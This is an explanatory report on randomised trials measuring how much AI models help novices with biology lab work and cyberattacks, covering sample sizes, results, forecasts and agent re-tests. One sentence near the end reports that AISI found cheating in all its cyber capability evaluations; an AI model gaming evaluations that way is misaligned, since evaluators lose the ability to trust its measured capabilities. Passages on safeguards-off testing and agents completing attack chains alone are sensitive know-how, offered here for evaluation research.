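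At Active Site, 25 people left early or missed too many sessions, 12 from the control arm and 13 from the AI arm. The main analysis included them, and a second covered only the 128 people who attended regularly. One secondary outcome was statistically significant only in the second analysis.

### Spotting problems in a published report

| Problem | Remedy the practitioners proposed | What a reader can check |
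|---|---|---|
| The model changes during the trial | A fixed version guaranteed by the developer | Does the report give exact versions and the dates of any changes? "ChatGPT" alone is not enough |
| Ordinary search includes AI | Technical blocks and an explicit list of permitted tools | Does it say how AI summaries were blocked? A control arm with plain "internet access" may have had AI |
| Participants share help or use AI secretly | Separate arms, monitoring and an amnesty | Does it count the rule-breakers and give results without them? If there is no count, perhaps nobody looked |
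| Participants differ in their skill with AI | Measure skill, stratify by it and offer training | Does it compare AI experience between the arms and show how much people used the model? |
| Expectations affect performance | Blinded markers and analysts, though this is only a partial fix | Does it compare effort and dropout between the arms, and say who was blinded? |

### How many people a trial needs

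The size of a trial depends on four choices: the success rate expected without AI, the smallest increase worth detecting, the significance level and the power. The significance level is the risk of a false alarm if AI makes no difference. Power is the chance of detecting the increase if it is real. For two equal arms, a standard formula gives the number of people in each:

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

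Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. The value of a is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, which allows for AI making people either better or worse at the task. The value of b is 0.84 for 80% power.

Take Active Site's control success rate of 6.6% and a rise of 15 percentage points to 21.6%, the size that METR gives as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find:

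n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0616 + 0.1693) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 81

At the stricter 0.005 level, a becomes 2.81 and the trial needs about 137 people per arm. The table also includes two higher control rates and a 1.42-fold rise, Hong and colleagues' later estimate for a typical task.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Per arm, 5% level | Per arm, 0.005 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 21.6% (15 points more) | 81 | 137 |
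| 6.6% | 9.4% (1.42 times) | About 1,500 | About 2,540 |
| 20% | 35% (15 points more) | 136 | 230 |
| 20% | 28.4% (1.42 times) | 405 | 686 |
| 50% | 65% (15 points more) | 167 | 283 |
| 50% | 71% (1.42 times) | 82 | 138 |

The advice to choose a task that hardly anyone can do without AI therefore suits only some purposes. A hard task makes a given rise in percentage points easier to detect but a given ratio far harder. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a 1.42-fold rise is less than 3 percentage points, and a trial would need about 3,000 people in total to detect it.

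These are minimum figures. The formula is less accurate when few people succeed, and a standard correction raises the first result from 81 to about 94.

Active Site planned for about 75 people per arm. It assumed that AI would raise the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, and chose 90% power and a one-sided 5% test, which can detect only an improvement. Specialists and forecasters who predicted the result expected a smaller increase on average, from 12% to 27%. With those rates, the same test and power would have required about 115 people per arm.

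The control arm's success rate on the core tasks was 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17%.

### The 2026 guidelines

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper, brings together advice from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. It sets out 33 guidelines under five principles, which a reader can treat as questions:

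- Does the outcome measure the ability that matters? (construct validity)
- Did access to AI cause the difference? (internal validity)
- To which people, tasks and settings does the result apply? (external validity)
- How large is the effect, and how certain is it? (statistical conclusion validity)
- Can other people check and repeat the work? (transparency, repeatability and verification)

Most of the guidelines are sound and would prevent problems the practitioners described. Researchers should measure participants' AI skill before randomising, stratify by it, and track who actually uses AI. They should also report effect sizes with margins of error, and say whether outsiders have checked the data and code.

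The paper also provides a useful template for stating results. Using it, the result of a hypothetical trial might read: "Among students with less than two weeks of laboratory experience, access to these models raised completion by 15 percentage points (95% interval 5 to 25), compared with internet search, over eight weeks." A wider claim, such as "AI helps people make weapons", would need more evidence.

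Some of the advice suits productivity studies better than studies of misuse. One guideline is to offer the control group access to the AI afterwards, which is fair for an office tool but unwise for a model with its safeguards off. Another is to share all research materials. Where those are sensitive, it is more realistic to give approved readers fuller access, as one practitioner suggests.

The most contentious recommendation is to use a significance level of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, on the grounds that false positives in a young field could set bad precedents. In dangerous-capability work, though, missing a real effect may be worse than raising a false alarm. A trial with 81 people per arm has an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point rise at a significance level of 0.05, but only about a 50% chance at 0.005. If a government read "not significant" as "safe", the stricter level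 would make it more likely to overlook a dangerous model.

The 0.005 level is more useful as a standard for claiming that AI has caused an effect. Anyone claiming that a model adds little risk should have to show that the data rule out an increase large enough to matter. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* allows for equivalence testing, which tests for this, and advises against dividing results into "significant" and "non-significant". It also acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following its framework improves research.

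### Should uplift studies seek statistical power?

Under the heading "Description over power", Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail how people use the model, what mistakes they make and where they get stuck. In their view, regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer.

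Their early work shows how much observation can reveal. Volunteers became confused when the model told them to press a red button that the equipment did not have. A success rate would not have explained that failure. The observation also suggested that models could refuse to give instructions for common biological laboratory equipment as a safeguard. Active Site's experience partly supports them. The trial lost much of its planned power because the researchers misjudged the difficulty, which made the records of people's progress through individual steps especially useful.

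Differences between people are a reason to run a larger randomised trial, because these differences tend to even out between the arms when there are enough participants. Description alone can't show what effect the AI had. The Los Alamos study had five people in each arm. If everyone had a 50% chance of success and the AI made no difference, the AI arm would still come out ahead 38% of the time. The AI arm would need at least four more successes than the control arm for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

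The team's rule for choosing a sample size is also weak. The team suggests dividing one by the chance that an attacker would give up on the AI after a failure, so a 1% chance would require about 100 people in the AI arm. The stated aim is to catch successful uplift that happens about 1% of the time. With 100 people, there is a 37% chance of seeing no such case, and reducing that chance to 5% would take about 300 people. Even then, one success would not prove that the person needed the AI.

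Gupta and colleagues applied thresholds fixed in advance, and their findings informed decisions about safeguards and deployment.

The two approaches are compatible, and the 2026 guidelines recommend collecting chat logs, screen recordings and interviews. Small observational studies are good for learning how people use a model and for designing a trial. Officials who intend to rely on a claim that a model does or does not add risk need a trial large enough to test that claim, and many trials are too small. The median study that the practitioners discussed had 110 participants. If half were in each arm and 6.6% of those without AI succeeded, AI would have to raise the success rate by about 19 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

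### Cost and staffing

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took the full attention of four people for more than a year. According to METR's account, the Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million. The cost of a trial is therefore comparable to that of a good question set, although evaluators can rerun a question set on every new model.

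According to METR's account, written by someone who helped run the trial, a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money, especially a shortage of people who can manage daily operations. Someone has to pilot the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit participants, then keep a laboratory running for weeks. A second trial should be quicker because the team has already solved many of these problems.

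According to the same account, most of the costs are fixed, and adding another model is straightforward once participants are in place. That is true if participants can choose between models, as they did in this trial, but finding out which model gives more uplift would take a separate arm for each one, with enough people in every arm. At Active Site's average of about $12,400 per participant, a trial with the 3,000 people needed to detect a 1.42-fold rise would cost about $37 million. Sharing the fixed costs across more people would lower that figure, but each participant would still need laboratory space, supplies and pay.

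## What the biology uplift studies found

In 2025, novices with AI did far better than novices with only the internet on biology problems they could solve at a computer. In Active Site's laboratory trial, novices with AI did no better than those with only the internet on the main test. A later study of the participants' notebooks found that many had started their lab work with the wrong pieces of DNA, which casts doubt on the explanation that they simply lacked practical skill.

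### How the Active Site trial worked

The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks. Three of these, which Hong and colleagues call the core sequence, were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA into plasmids (cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The other two were a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid and a final task in measuring RNA.

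Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked and work on several at once.

The 76 people in the control arm had search engines, YouTube, online textbooks and scientific databases. The 77 in the AI arm had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, filters that screen conversations for dangerous content, so those filters can't explain the result. A model can still refuse a request because of its training, however.

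### The registered results

Four of the 77 people in the AI arm completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the control arm. The table also shows the success rate for each task. Where the trial paper's main text doesn't give a rate, the table uses the rounded figure from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | AI arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
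| All three core tasks (primary outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| Liquid handling (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |

The risk ratio for the primary outcome was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI access cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half. If two more people in the AI arm had succeeded, that arm would have had the higher success rate.

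By a standard calculation, the 95% interval for the difference between the arms runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the control arm to about 7 in favour of the AI arm. A 15-point rise is well outside that range. The trial can't show whether AI helped a little, but it is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not help these novices a lot with the whole sequence in eight weeks.

The cell culture result is the most suggestive of a benefit from AI among the individual results. The AI arm's success rate was 13.5 percentage points higher, which narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended regularly, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it, a significant difference (P = 0.025). In a preplanned exploratory analysis, the AI arm also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

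Hong and colleagues conclude that AI improved performance in cell culture. They are probably right, but their evidence is weaker than that wording suggests. The main analysis missed the threshold for statistical significance even with a one-sided test for improvement, and cell culture was one of four secondary outcomes tested without correction for multiple comparisons. Analysing only regular attenders also loses some of the protection of randomisation, because having AI may have affected who kept coming. This is less of a worry because similar numbers dropped out of each arm.

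### The analyses added later

Because so few people finished, the researchers tried to use more of the data by fitting one statistical model to the results of all five tasks. The model accounted for differences in difficulty between tasks and in skill between people. This analysis was post hoc, meaning they designed it after learning the trial's results.

The statistical model estimated a risk ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For a typical task of this kind, including tasks the trial did not test, the estimate was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps with such a task was about 86%.

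The estimated ratio for the whole sequence is above 1, although fewer people completed it with AI, because the statistical model treats the tasks as related. The AI arm's better results in cell culture and virus production therefore raise the estimate. Treating the tasks as related is reasonable when only nine people in total finished the sequence. But both intervals include 1, so even this more sensitive analysis does not establish that AI helped.

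The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The AI arm was ahead on 21 of them, all except the final step of cloning. These leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who never starts a task is missing from every later step, so a small early lead can carry through the whole list. A second model avoids this problem by using the furthest step each person reached. Depending on the task, it gave a probability of 81% to 96% that AI helped people get further.

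These results suggest that the models helped people get started. People in the AI arm began more of the tasks and submitted their first requests for materials sooner. Whether that matters for safety depends on how much time people have. The trial ended too soon to show whether those who had got further after eight weeks would be more likely to finish in six months, or were stuck at a step that the model couldn't help with.

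### What forecasters had expected

Active Site had asked for predictions while the trial was still running. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, as Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table gives median predictions for the core sequence. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

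| Group | Control arm | AI arm | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Everyone surveyed | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The virologists were the least accurate, mainly because they greatly overestimated what novices could do without help. People who have done a procedure for years may forget how hard it was to learn. But the virologists expected a smaller ratio for the effect of AI than the superforecasters did, and theirs almost matches the later pooled estimate of 1.32. That could easily be luck in a group of 17, and Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between groups are uncertain.

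The survey also asked how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems right because the trial tested one kind of attacker with one generation of models.

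### Where the cloning attempts failed

Cloning was the one core task on which the AI arm did worse. Participants first had to work out which of 17 pieces of DNA would form each plasmid, and by what method. This step can be done at a computer. They then had to assemble the pieces at the bench.

According to the trial's original coding, 56 of the 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials had solved the puzzle and requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) went on to make both plasmids, which made inexperience with lab work look like the main obstacle.

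Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, checked this against the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many participants had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. The researchers therefore recoded all participants by the DNA they had used in their last attempt.

| Stage reached in the AI arm | People | Lost since the previous stage |
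|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI arm | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 | 27 |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 4 |
| Made both plasmids | 12 | 17 |

Only 29 people had a workable plan, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. A smaller share of the people with a workable plan therefore failed at the bench work than the original coding implied. More people went wrong over what to use and how to use it (31) than failed after getting both right (17).

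If the models' mistakes caused much of the failure, better models could remove that part of the barrier without anyone becoming more skilful. This weakens a popular reading of the trial, that AI can supply knowledge but practical skill will keep novices out. If all 60 people who requested materials had used the right pieces and method, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have made both plasmids. That is 32% of the AI arm, twice the actual rate.

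That calculation shows how much good advice could matter, but the 41% does not estimate its effect, because the 29 people were not a random sample of the arm. Those who chose the right DNA may have been more careful or more knowledgeable, and would probably do better at the bench. If so, giving correct plans to the others would produce fewer than 25 successes. Rodriguez and colleagues similarly note that nobody can know whether the people who used the wrong pieces would have failed anyway.

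The rate also rose because removing people who could not have succeeded always increases the success rate of those who remain. Nobody could make the plasmids from the wrong DNA, so all 12 successes had to be among the 29. With only 29 people, the 95% interval around 41% is wide, from about 26% to 59%.

Participants in the control arm, who had the internet but no model, completed cloning about as often as those in the AI arm, at 18%. The models' mistakes can explain why AI didn't help with this task, but the task was evidently hard for people who relied on the internet too.

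A trial could settle this by giving a third group a plan that specialists have already checked. If most of that group still failed, the barrier would be practical skill. If many more succeeded, the quality of advice would matter most, and evaluators could track much of the risk by testing the models' plans.

### Trials of planning and problem-solving

Trials done entirely on a computer have found much larger effects. The most extensive is *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Scale AI and SecureBio. Novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The group with AI could use several models from the same generation as those used in Active Site's trial, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro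 and Claude Opus 4.

The ratio of 4.16 is a misleading measure of how well the novices did. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, reports accuracy of about 5% without AI and 17% with it. That is a real improvement of 12 percentage points, but novices with AI still got most of the problems wrong. Those rounded figures give a plain ratio of about 3.4 and an odds ratio of about 3.9, so 4.16 may be an odds ratio, which makes an effect sound larger than it is.

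The design also has weaknesses. Ten people without a science background did most of the question sets and therefore produced much of the evidence on them. They alternated between working with AI and without it in a fixed order. Another 47 people, with scientific training and some programming experience, did the longer coding tasks and typically completed one each. A few participants also found some of the public questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on one set early.

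Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four question sets that had an expert score. However, the experts might have done considerably better with more time, since they had 15 to 30 minutes for each question while the novices had ample time.

Models alone often did better than the novices who were using them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with model access scored 28%, while o3 alone scored 43.8%. The novices were adding mistakes, asking poor questions or overruling good answers. A user can avoid this on a written test by pasting in the question and accepting the reply, but not in a laboratory, where the user has to notice what is going wrong and describe it.

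Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of these participants had little difficulty getting information that could be relevant to misuse, despite safeguards. This figure is self-reported, and novices may not recognise when a model has left something important out.

AISI's study also found that AI helped non-experts write laboratory protocols. Participants with AI were almost five times as likely to write a protocol graded as feasible as those with only the internet. As with the Scale AI study, that ratio is hard to interpret without a success rate. The study also didn't test whether participants could carry out their protocols in a lab, which is where Active Site's participants began to have trouble.

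Earlier trials of planning had found little uplift. RAND's 2024 red-team study found no significant difference between the attack plans of teams with a chatbot and those of teams with only the internet. OpenAI's trial that year had 100 participants, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of them were given GPT-4, and the gains were too small to be statistically significant. Unlike most later trials, this one included specialists, but GPT-4 is far too old for the result to indicate what a specialist could do with a current model.

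Anthropic has also run its own trials with novices, on Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. Zhang and colleagues report that these found notable uplift on planning how to acquire biological weapons, and that the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter protections to Claude Opus 4. Developers have an interest in reassuring results from tests of their own products, so this finding, which led to more restrictions on Anthropic, is less suspect than a reassuring one would be. Its main limitation is size, since Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies had as few as 8 to 10 participants.

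The planning trials' results probably differ for several reasons, including the tasks and the marking. But the trend is consistent with models improving. GPT-4 gave little help with written work in 2024, and its successors gave a lot in 2025.

### The Los Alamos pilot

Los Alamos ran a much smaller study of bench work. Ten employees with no laboratory experience had about three days to put a piece of DNA into harmless bacteria and get them to produce proinsulin, the substance from which the body makes insulin. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet.

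On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had succeeded. If AI made no difference, the AI group would still lead by at least as much as it did after the first attempt about a quarter of the time by chance, and by at least as much as it did after the second about half the time.

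Even these figures don't measure what people could do alone, because specialists helped anyone who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the results are consistent with uplift, but the same results are equally consistent with no uplift.

The observations are more interesting than the success rates. Almost everyone in both arms got through the first day, but people in the control arm fell behind on the second, when they had to pick out a colony of bacteria and grow it to the right density. Users also complained that o1's answers were too long and slowed the work down, though the same answers would have earned points on a test that scores completeness.

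### Why high test scores didn't lead to success in the laboratory

Some of the gap arises because the studies compared different things. The test on which o3 outscored virologists compared a model with people, using questions that specialists had written in technical language. Active Site compared two groups of people, both of which had the internet. More than half of the control arm grew cells successfully without any AI, so even a very knowledgeable model had limited room to help with a task that people can learn from a video.

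That still leaves the question of why such knowledgeable models didn't help more with the hard tasks.

#### Practical skill

Biologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for skills that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words, such as keeping samples free of contamination or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Question sets don't test whether a user has these skills. In Active Site's exit survey, participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because a video can show the hand movements.

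But cell culture, the task that was supposed to depend most on tacit knowledge, was the easiest of the core three. In the control arm, 55% of participants managed it, although Hong and colleagues had expected it to be hard without a mentor. If beginners can learn this skill from the internet in eight weeks, it is not much of a barrier to begin with.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on lab inexperience to prevent misuse, since the simplest routes need only basic laboratory skills. The cell culture result partly supports this argument. The results on the other core tasks support it less, because 17 people in the AI arm had a workable cloning plan and still failed, and fewer than one in five in either arm produced the virus. A lack of practical skill did hold people back, but it is not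 a dependable safeguard.

#### Wrong advice

The evidence that the models gave wrong advice is the most direct, because researchers could read what the models told people. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for cloning. People in the AI arm placed their first orders sooner than those in the control arm, but got their orders right at about the same rate. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

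Between the second and eighth weeks, participants in the AI arm became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those in the control arm became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both arms reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the change probably reflects experience with the models and not just the difficulty of the work.

A novice usually can't spot a wrong answer and ask again, as a specialist often can, and may spend a week on an experiment that had no chance of working. This helps explain why a model can score well on a test and still be a poor guide through a procedure in which every step has to work.

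#### Poor prompting

The participants may not have used the models as effectively as they could have. They had four hours of general training, and 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. The Scale AI study supports this explanation, since its novices scored lower than models they had access to.

Hong and colleagues found that neither the amount of text people exchanged with the models nor the number of images they uploaded predicted success in cell culture. This is limited evidence that heavier use didn't help. People who are struggling may ask more questions, which would hide any benefit, and the interval around the estimate was wide. These measures also don't show how well people used the models.

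Poor prompting is hard to separate from poor advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models performed badly on poorly written prompts. When a novice left out an essential detail and the model responded with a guess instead of a clarifying question, one could fairly blame either the prompt or the response. The distinction still matters for predicting future risk, because practice would improve people's prompts even if the models stayed the same, and better models could make good prompting less important.

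#### Too few successes

Nine of the 153 participants succeeded on the primary outcome, so the trial could have missed a worthwhile effect. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this, and their pooled estimate of 1.42 is consistent with a modest benefit. Some of the apparent gap between test and laboratory results may therefore exist because the trial was too small to confirm a real but small effect.

Chance can't account for all of it. The trial had enough people to show that an increase as large as forecasters predicted is very unlikely, and the Scale AI study found a several-fold improvement with models of the same generation. The best explanation for the cloning failures is that the models gave wrong advice and novices couldn't recognise it. A lack of practical skill explains some of the other failures. Poor prompting probably made things worse, but only a trial that trains people thoroughly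 in using AI could show by how much.

The laboratory result could also be a poor guide to real attacks. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, simplified the cloning and never asked anyone to connect the tasks, all of which made the work easier than a real project. But a real attacker might have longer than eight weeks and could practise with the models at home, which participants were not allowed to do. METR adds that other companies may take months to build tools that make a new model more useful, so a trial run soon after the model's release could miss part of its effect. METR also says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate what would happen outside them.

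### What has changed with newer models

No published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with 2026 models, so the evidence about them is indirect. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled Active Site's participants, and that poorly written prompts affect them much less. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. This inference is sensible because the reanalysis identified a specific obstacle and the newer models seem to have removed much of it, but it remains a prediction because the other obstacles are still there.

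Newer models still make mistakes in planning this kind of work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), published in October, tests models on designing and planning complete cloning projects. GPT-6 Astra did best but passed only 27% of the tasks that required a full protocol. Few failures came from a lack of basic knowledge. More often, a plan was nearly right but contained an error that an experienced molecular biologist would have caught in a routine check.

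When GPT-6 Astra had ten attempts at each task, it solved 36 of the 50 (72%) at least once, compared with 27% on a single attempt. The difference gives a rough idea of how much expertise helps the user. Someone who can recognise a good plan among ten attempts could get a workable protocol for most of the tasks, while a novice who has to trust the first answer would get one for about a quarter of them.

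The two findings are compatible. Active Site's cloning puzzle was simpler than real cloning, and its participants needed the model to get a few specific choices right. A model could now get those choices right reliably and still fail to plan a harder project from beginning to end.

After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters expected little change. Their median prediction was that 7% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Half of them predicted between 6% and 7.5% for 2026, which is surprisingly close agreement given that one extra success in a group of 77 would move the result by 1.3 points. After overestimating the effect of AI the first time, they may now be underestimating it. They made these predictions before the reanalysis, which gives a reason to expect more from newer models.

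They said they would raise their median estimate of the risk of a huge human-caused outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7% if a repeat of the study found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. It makes sense that the risk would rise by a smaller factor than the success rate, because most of what could cause such an outbreak, including accidents in professional laboratories, has nothing to do with novices using AI.

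## Assessing help with cyberattacks

A cyberattack takes place on computers, so a model with the right software tools can carry out the steps itself, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to do the bench work however good the model's advice is. Evaluators therefore test both how much a model helps a person and how far it gets alone, and in 2026 the two kinds of test gave very different results.

### The RAND trial

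AISI commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps attackers who are less skilled than expert hackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 participants, run from September 2025 to January 2026. Half of the participants had AI and half worked without it. RAND also grouped participants by skill and compared novices with "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

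The tasks involved working with networks, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. RAND arranged them in three attack chains, each a series of questions that takes the participant through a practice attack. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used the models as chatbots and had eight hours for the harder challenges, according to Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues' *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), a follow-up by four of the same researchers.

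| Result | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from AI in completing the easiest chain | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Completing the harder chains | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI |
| Speed with AI, among those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |

The gains in completion were generally not statistically significant. The 18-point gain for novices may be real, but chance can easily produce a gap that size in a small group. Suppose that half the participants were novices, split evenly between the arms, and that 30% of them finished the chain without AI and 48% with it. The 95% interval for the difference would run from about 3 points in favour of the control arm to 39 in favour of the AI arm. At those rates, a trial would need about 111 novices in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting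 an 18-point gain.

The comparison between tiers is even weaker. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the larger gain for novices may reflect "skill-levelling", in which AI helps weaker performers most. If the technical tier in the invented case were as large as the novice tier, the 13-point gap between the two tiers' gains would have a margin of error of about 30 points.

The failures on the harder chains are good evidence that 2025 chatbots did not enable most participants to carry out such attacks. If nobody in an AI arm of 78 people succeeds, the true success rate is unlikely to be above about 4%. Results for individual questions show more of people's partial progress, and novices gained most on the first questions in the chains. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, instead of helping equally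 with every step. A model that gets beginners started could increase the number of people who attempt an attack, even if few of them finish, so the researchers urge AI companies to avoid enabling new would-be attackers. However, part of the measured gain may have arisen because people in the control arm were disappointed at being denied AI and gave up sooner.

### Speed and refusals

The speed figures were not statistically significant either. They cover only the people who finished, and although access to AI was assigned at random, it can affect who finishes, so the figures are not a clean randomised comparison.

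Suppose that 20 novices in each arm would finish without AI, in four hours on average, and that AI cuts their average to two hours. If AI also enables 20 weaker novices to finish in six hours each, the average among those who finish in the AI arm will be four hours, the same as in the control arm. The comparison would show no benefit, although AI helped all 40 people. AI can also appear to save time when it makes nobody faster, if its wrong answers lead slower participants to give up and only the quicker ones count towards the average.

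A fairer method is to report the share of all participants in each arm who had finished after each hour, so that people who never finish stay in the comparison.

Refusals also affected the results. Half of the people in the AI arm got at least one refusal, and 40% of those, roughly 16 people, needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured how much help people got from models with at least some safeguards on.

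A trial with safeguards on does not measure how much the models could help with safeguards off, because a low uplift figure could mean either that the model lacked the ability or that it refused to help. A third arm with safeguards off would help separate these explanations, though developers and ethics committees might reasonably hesitate to give novices such a model.

Tests with safeguards off are more urgent because open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone can remove, are only months behind closed ones. AISI found that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A capability that AISI finds in a closed model may therefore be available without safeguards within about half a year.

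### The same challenges with 2026 agents

After the trial, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour, including those that almost all the human participants had failed. Using the models cost less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and they stepped in only when processes stalled.

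The models in the re-test were newer than those in the 2025 trial, and they ran commands themselves, whereas participants in the trial had to act on a chatbot's advice. The re-test can't show how much each change contributed. Running the 2025 models as agents on the same challenges would help separate the two effects.

A small gain for people using 2025 models is weak evidence of what 2026 models can do alone. In the trial, which RAND published in May 2026, a person could misread good advice, leave an important detail out of a question or get discouraged. An agent doesn't depend on a person for each step, so those problems don't limit it. The trial was also out of date when it was published, because its newest models were about nine months old.

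No novices took part in the follow-up, although its title claims that agents put these attacks "within reach of novices". The researchers knew the challenges and could recognise a stalled process, but a beginner might struggle to install the software or direct it at a real target. Still, the claim is more plausible than a similar claim about biology, because someone who gets the agent running has no laboratory work to do.

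One model also used progress that a different model had already made on a target system. Sperisen and colleagues warn that agents could exploit real systems whose owners have not fully cleaned up after an earlier attack. Evaluators who don't restore every practice system between attempts may credit one model with another's work.

### How AISI uses simulated networks

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are networks built to mimic real-world systems. The evaluators connect an agent to the network, give it a goal such as finding a protected piece of data, and let it work alone over many steps. They usually switch off the developer's filters against cyber misuse.

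Evaluators can record whether the agent reached the final goal and how many steps it completed. Counting steps shows progress before any model can finish the attack, but a model that completes 31 of 32 steps may still fail to reach the goal. The number of complete attacks is easier to interpret.

One of AISI's ranges has 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026, finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version finished it in 6 of 10. If the two versions were equally capable, the later one would still lead by at least this much nearly one time in five, so these results alone don't establish that the model improved. Small gains in reliability can make a large difference in a long attack. If every step were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96.3% chance of completing each step to finish the range 30% of the time,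 and a 98.4% chance to finish it 60% of the time.

The result also depends on how much computing evaluators allow. AISI found that raising the limit changes which tasks agents can solve and how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving. It warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

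In the same month, AISI reported that it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore have to check how a model reached the goal, as they did with the rebuilt biology tools.

### The trend and the newest range

In December 2025, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling every eight months. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* adds that models solved apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from less than 10% two years earlier. In 2025, a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time.

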